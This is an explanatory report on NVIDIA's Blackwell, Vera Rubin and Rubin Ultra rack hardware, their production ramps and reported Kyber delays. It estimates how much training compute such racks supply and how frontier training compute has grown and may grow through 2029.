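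Developers took about a year after the first shipments to show that Blackwell racks could support long training runs. In December 2025 NVIDIA said that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 on NVIDIA hardware, including Hopper GPUs and GB200 NVL72 racks. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had designed GPT-5.3-Codex for GB200 NVL72 racks and trained it on them. Neither statement gives the number of GPUs or says which stages of training ran on Blackwell, and much of GPT-5.2's training may have run on Hopper. NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model is clearer evidence of training on Blackwell, because it was trained in NVFP4, a format that Hopper has no circuits for.

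### Rubin's simpler tray and faster ramp

NVIDIA rebuilt the compute tray for Vera Rubin. Chu and colleagues report that cables were the major point of failure in assembling GB200 and GB300 racks, so the new tray has none. Two boards at the back each carry two GPUs and a CPU. Slim modules at the front hold the network cards, and a circuit board across the middle joins front and back through plug-in connectors. Huang said in January 2026 that assembling a tray now takes five minutes instead of two hours. For the 18 trays in a rack, that would cut 36 hours of work to an hour and a half.

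NVIDIA also added a stiffener and a two-part metal lid to the GPU package to stop it from warping. NVIDIA sells the Vera Rubin rack in one configuration, whereas GB200 customers could also choose a version that spread the GPUs over two racks. It gives cloud companies less freedom to alter the design.

These changes keep the backplane. The new trays plug into copper NVLink cabling through the same kind of connectors, in the same positions, as the GB200's, and each link runs faster. Customers began receiving racks in volume only in the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to know how well they hold up over months of training.

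Installation seems easier with Rubin. In The Information's *Nvidia's New Rubin Servers Offer Early Relief to Cloud Providers*, several executives at cloud companies said that, based on their first tests, they expected far less difficulty than with Grace Blackwell in 2025. The article gives no failure rates.

Outsiders found it hard to tell when production of Vera Rubin had begun. Huang announced it in January 2026, in March and again at the end of May, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, customers received their first samples only in February. In its May announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said production shipments would start in the autumn. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) still relied on results from engineering samples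 in late July. These claims are consistent if "production" meant making chips, which starts months before a finished rack leaves the factory.

Wccftech reported a rumour that a redesigned heat spreader, the metal lid that draws heat from the GPU, had delayed Rubin. It later cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report that shipments to the large cloud companies would start in July. NVIDIA had promised production shipments in the second half of 2026, so any delay fit within its schedule.

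Sales then rose quickly. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, which ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That was less than a fifth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for the quarter, but nearly double the $11 billion Blackwell brought in during the quarter to January 2025.

On 1 December Ian Buck, NVIDIA's head of large-scale computing, said that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. iNews24's *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'* (2026), a Korean report of his talk, adds that customers received racks one month after the first production rack was finished, and describes the ramp as NVIDIA's fastest. The ramp can be fairly compared only with Blackwell's early months, because by August 2025 NVIDIA was making about four times as many Blackwell racks a month. However, each Rubin GPU has 3.5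 times the peak FP8 speed of a Blackwell GPU, so 1,000 Rubin racks a month add about 80% as much FP8 capacity as Blackwell production did then.

EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that the investment bank Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for the Rubin family from 2.02 million units to 1.63 million. Nomura blamed low yields of the newest high-bandwidth memory, limited packaging capacity at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling denser systems. It expects some late-2026 deliveries to move to early 2027, and raised its 2027 forecast of NVL72 racks from 66,000 to 75,000.

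Nomura's unit estimate is hard to reconcile with Buck's figure. If a unit is one GPU, 1.63 million would fill about 22,600 racks, far more than a few months would yield at just over 1,000 racks a month. Nomura may be counting chips that NVIDIA has made but not yet delivered in racks. The size of the cut is therefore more reliable as evidence of a shortage than the total is as a count of the GPUs developers have.

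### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

NVIDIA planned to follow Vera Rubin in 2027 with Rubin Ultra and a new rack, Kyber. Kyber's compute trays stand on edge so that 144 GPU packages fit into one NVLink domain, twice as many as in the Oberon rack. The 144 in its full name, Kyber NVL144, is the number of packages, not dies.

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would be delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes the part at fault, a large circuit board called the midplane. It sits between the compute trays and the switch trays and replaces the cable backplane, so every link between GPUs runs through it. According to trade analyses, the board measures nearly a square metre and has 78 layers, made by bonding three 26-layer boards. Its copper tracks are at most 25 micrometres apart, and their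 electrical properties must stay within 5% of their design values or signals degrade.

Replacing the midplane with cables would take more than 20,000 of them. After the trouble with Blackwell's 5,000 cables, NVIDIA had good reason to prefer one rigid board. But the midplane would shift much of the risk from assembly to manufacturing, because a technician can replace a bad cable, while a fault inside the board's 78 bonded layers can ruin the whole board.

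SemiAnalysis also reported on the other ways of building a larger Rubin Ultra domain:

| Rubin Ultra system | Construction | Status reported in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | One Oberon rack | Still planned |
| NVL72x2 | Two Oberon racks back to back, joined by copper | Cancelled |
| NVL144 | One Kyber rack | Delayed to 2028 |
| NVL576 | Eight Oberon racks joined by optical links | Probably delayed or limited to small volumes |

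The NVL72x2 was a stopgap for Kyber. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA dropped it because large cloud companies objected to its unusual shape and to the work of running two joined racks as one machine. The NVL576 depends on switches with optical parts built into the package, which SemiAnalysis does not expect to be ready until the Feynman generation. Even before the reported delay, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) expected in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* that NVIDIA would build the NVL576 only in small numbers for testing.

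NVIDIA has also reportedly shrunk the Rubin Ultra GPU, which it had planned to build with four large dies per package, twice as many as in Rubin. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* had already described warping and heat problems in the four-die package. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had cancelled that package and kept only a two-die version with about half the performance.

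TweakTown and Wccftech suggested that NVIDIA could preserve performance by mounting two-die packages in groups on the same board. That works for a board but not for a rack that holds a fixed number of packages. Patel and colleagues describe the original Kyber design as having 72 trays with two packages each, and the 2026 version as having 36 trays with four. Both hold 144 packages, so using two-die packages instead of four-die ones reduces the rack from 576 dies to 288. With two-die packages, an Oberon rack of Rubin Ultra GPUs would have 144 dies, the same number as a Vera Rubin rack, so any gain in speed would have to come from better dies or memory.

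If the report is right, the largest NVLink domain available in quantity in 2027 will still have 72 GPUs. NVIDIA would sell more Oberon racks to make up for the missing Kyber racks, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, while AMD and Google could offer larger domains. Developers could still enlarge their training runs by connecting more racks over the slower network. Very large mixture-of-experts models would be affected most, because their experts may not fit well within 72 GPUs.

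NVIDIA denied that its Kyber rack was delayed, telling Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not answer when asked whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. On 15 July Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber report (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Taiwanese suppliers quoted in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) thought a delay was unlikely to change NVIDIA's plans for its chips, but that does not establish whether the rack is late.

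NVIDIA's response to the mask flaw is a reason to read the denial cautiously. In August 2024 the company also answered a report of a delay by saying that production was on track, then confirmed the mask change less than four weeks later. It has not confirmed any problem this time. SemiAnalysis has named the part and the cause, but it relies largely on supply-chain sources that others cannot check. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said in NVIDIA's quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track", again without giving a date for Kyber.

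## The yearly schedule and the size of training runs

NVIDIA has kept roughly to its yearly schedule so far, but only every second release is a new chip design. Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. The rest came from using more chips and running them for longer.

### From a two-year to a one-year rhythm

NVIDIA launched its Ampere GPUs in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) dates the first sign of a yearly schedule to a financial presentation in October 2023. In June 2024 Huang extended the roadmap to 2027 and named Rubin and Vera for the first time. In March 2025 he added Feynman for 2028. Customers want this much notice because they must arrange land, power, cooling and money for a data centre years before its racks exist.

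Nvidia plans to release a new GPU architecture every couple of years and an updated product every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

| Generation | Kind of step | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | New GPU, new rack | Second half of 2024 | First sales in late 2024, racks in volume by May 2025 |
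| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Upgrade | Second half of 2025 | First sales in the second quarter of 2025 |
| Vera Rubin | New GPU and CPU, same rack design | Second half of 2026 | First sales between August and October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | Upgrade, with a new rack | Second half of 2027 | New rack reportedly delayed to 2028 |
| Feynman | New GPU and CPU | 2028 | Not yet due |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated the first-sale dates for GB200 and GB300. These dates refer to when chips were sold, and the chips may not be running yet. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had recorded no Vera Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives the company's forecast for the next quarter, which NVIDIA met.

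Blackwell Ultra followed the first Blackwell racks by about half a year, partly because Blackwell was late. Vera Rubin came more than a year after Blackwell Ultra, so the two new designs, Blackwell and Rubin, were nearly two years apart, about the same gap as under the old schedule. Blackwell Ultra did not speed up FP8, so peak FP8 speed per GPU rose only once in that time, by a factor of 3.5. This averages about 1.9 times a year, compared with about 1.3 times a year for BF16.

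Rubin Ultra may add little for training in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) lists 5 exaflops of FP8 for the planned rack, compared with 1.2 for Vera Rubin. The planned rack would be about four times as fast but have four times as many dies, so each die would be hardly any faster. If SemiAnalysis is right that NVIDIA has shrunk the GPU and delayed the rack, the next large step would come in 2028.

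Feynman is the next new design. NVIDIA plans to stack its dies, which fits more silicon into a package, and to pair the GPU with a new CPU called Rosa. TSMC will make it on a 1.6-nanometre process, according to Peddie (2026) in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote*. Optical links are to join eight Kyber racks into one NVLink domain of 1,152 GPUs. The roadmap gives no speed for Feynman, so its effect on training is unknown. Huang resigned before the November 2026 results, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, so Feynman will arrive under new management.

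### How much compute a rack provides

The compute available for a training run follows from four numbers:

Training compute = number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s per GPU × utilisation × seconds

A training run on 1,000 GB200 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8. This is 72,000 GPUs × 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per GPU × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds.

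| 1,000 racks, 90 days, 40% utilisation | GB200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| BF16 | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days of FP8 training, 1,000 GB200 racks would do twice that amount of computation, and 1,000 Vera Rubin racks (about a month's production) would do nearly eight times the Grok 4 amount. The FP8 row is more relevant for large developers, since Epoch AI believes that major AI labs now widely train in 8-bit formats.

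A utilisation of 40% is a generous assumption for FP8. NVIDIA's engineers reached 21% with DeepSeek-V3, and at that rate the 1,000 GB200 racks would provide 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP, hardly more than they would in BF16 at 40%. Breakdowns reduce the total further by cutting into training time.

With faster racks, developers need fewer of them to reach the compute thresholds set in some laws. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the assumptions above, nine GB200 racks or three Vera Rubin racks could reach that total in 90 days of training in FP8. Nine GB200 racks cost a large cloud company about $35 million. The threshold counts operations regardless of their precision, so a developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 reaches it sooner on the same hardware. NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model took 6.6 × 10^24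 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 90 GB200 racks or 26 Vera Rubin racks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

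Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor in the formula to find the sources of growth, using a broader set of leading models going back to 2018. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth multiplier divided by the sum of those logarithms.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
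| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

The three increases multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly for these models, because some models lack data on every factor. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch left it out because it had figures for only 22 models. Among the five largest models at any time, nearly half of the growth came from using more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes most of the growth to larger systems, some with more than 100,000 chips.

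The growth of the largest data centres gives a separate estimate of what better hardware adds. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every 10 months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing the first factor by the second shows that computing per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. That nearly equals the growth in chip speed in the table, though Epoch used different data.

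Longer runs will probably contribute less to the growth of training compute in future. A developer who wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve exponentially at a rate g, the value of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and the price-performance of hardware improves 1.35-fold. The combined improvement is about fourfold a year, so g is about 1.4 per year and the best length is about 8.6 months.

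If its trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Developers can add new chips during a run, which weakens the argument for waiting. Epoch AI estimates that run length has recently grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and expects it to grow by 10–20% a year through 2030. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

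### What one new generation can add

A developer short of power gains much less from a new generation than the peak speeds suggest. The GPUs in 1,000 GB200 racks draw up to 86 MW. The same power would run the GPUs in about 520 Vera Rubin racks at their full power setting. Over 90 days, the Vera Rubin racks would provide 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8, 1.8 times as much as the GB200 racks. In BF16 they would provide 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the GB200 racks. A new gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so releasing new chips every year cannot by itself increase the available power every year.

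Epoch estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a range of 36–66%, so a fixed budget buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute, so higher spending has contributed more to that growth than cheaper computing.

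Performance per dollar also rises in steps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then doubled in about a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By Epoch AI's measure, GB300 gives 32% more performance per dollar than GB200, but the whole gain comes from FP4. In FP8 the two GPUs are equally fast and GB300 costs more, so it gives about 12% less per dollar.

The supply of memory and packaging limits how many GPUs NVIDIA can sell, even if customers can pay for more. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario, projected that factories would double their raw capacity for HBM and advanced packaging every year. Because new products are harder to make, it projected that output of finished chips would grow by a factor of only 1.65 a year. When memory and packaging are scarce, putting more dies in each package makes each GPU faster but reduces the number of GPUs that can be made.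 Dean expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, with a factor of 2.4 coming from its larger area of silicon.

Developers also need the same hardware for work other than training. Dean guessed that in 2026 a leading developer would use 40% of its compute for training runs, 28% for serving customers, 20% for generating training data, and most of the rest for experiments and automated research. New racks seem to help inference more than training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

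A company's fleet can have far more computing power than any one training run uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had as much computing power as 1.7 million H100s. Using 40% of that for 90 days in FP8, again at 40% utilisation, would give 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about eight times Grok 4's total. No publicly known run is that large. OpenAI's chips are spread over several sites, which makes a single large run harder, and it may have preferred to use them for many smaller jobs.

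### Growth from 2027 to 2029

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would soon need very large sites. The table shows how many Vera Rubin racks these runs would need, assuming each lasts 90 days and uses FP8 at 40% utilisation.

| End of year | Compute on trend (FLOP) | Vera Rubin racks | GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 × 10^27 | 1,250 | 0.2 GW |
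| 2027 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 6,200 | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 31,000 | 5 GW |

The 2026 run looks feasible. The 2027 run would need all of Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch expects to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The 2028 run would probably need several sites working together, a much longer run, or faster chips than Rubin.

The main argument for continued fast growth is that frontier developers can still take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of them at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity then and internally forecast more than 10 GW in 2027. Demand was also growing, with Anthropic's annualised revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Peddie reports that Huang put orders for Blackwell and Vera Rubin through 2027 at $1 trillion.

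The two companies can increase their compute faster than the world's stock grows only for a limited time, because their share of it can't rise forever. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. After that they could grow only as fast as total production. Epoch calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

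Slower construction could make the slowdown start earlier. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because the developer moves from renting GPUs to building data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Investors who wait for results before funding the next step then wait longer each time. Epoch projects that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of total compute.

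Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, expects rising costs to slow the growth of training compute. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute of frontier training systems grows 3.55 times a year and their cost 2.35 times. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, costs $22–28 billion by this estimate, so a 2028 system that followed the trend would cost about $120–155 billion. If spending stopped growing at that level, compute would grow only through better price-performance, at about 1.4 times a year.

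The evidence up to late 2026 favours fast growth in the near term. In its argument about construction times, Epoch assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, but by November 2026 it estimated that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. The capacity of all AI chips sold was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, with no clear sign of slowing since 2024. These figures don't show that anyone will finance the much larger systems of 2028 and 2029, which is what the two sides disagree about.

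Nesov also argues that the memory in one NVLink domain limits the practical size of a model. A GB200 rack has about 14 TB of HBM, and a GB300 or Vera Rubin rack about 21 TB. A model with 20 trillion parameters would take up 20 TB in an 8-bit format, which leaves almost no room in a 21 TB rack for the data the GPUs must keep for each user's conversation. The Kyber rack, as first planned, would have 147 TB. Google's TPU systems already have larger domains, so Nesov expects them to keep an advantage for models with tens of trillions of parameters until 2028.

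Nesov accepts that this limits only efficiency, since developers can spread a model over many domains. The limit matters less for the main stage of training, where little data has to cross between racks, as the DeepSeek-V3 layout showed. It matters more for serving users and for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many long answers and training software adjusts it according to their scores. A delay to Kyber would hold developers back more if they spend more of their training compute on reinforcement learning.

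### A forecast from 2025 against events

Dean's forecast is specific enough to compare with what happened. It gives computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same total speed.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
| Leading developer's compute, late 2025 | About 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
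| Leading developer's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion reported (OpenAI) |
| Rubin's 16-bit speed | 6 petaflops | 4 petaflops |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) |

The forecast was close on the supply of chips and on how many one company would have. It overestimated Rubin's 16-bit speed because NVIDIA put most of the improvement into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The largest known training run is an eighth of the predicted size.

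In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed its *AI 2027* forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and similarly judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no single run had used more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but its uncertainty was extremely wide because developers no longer publish these figures. This lack of disclosure also affects the fivefold trend, since Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025.
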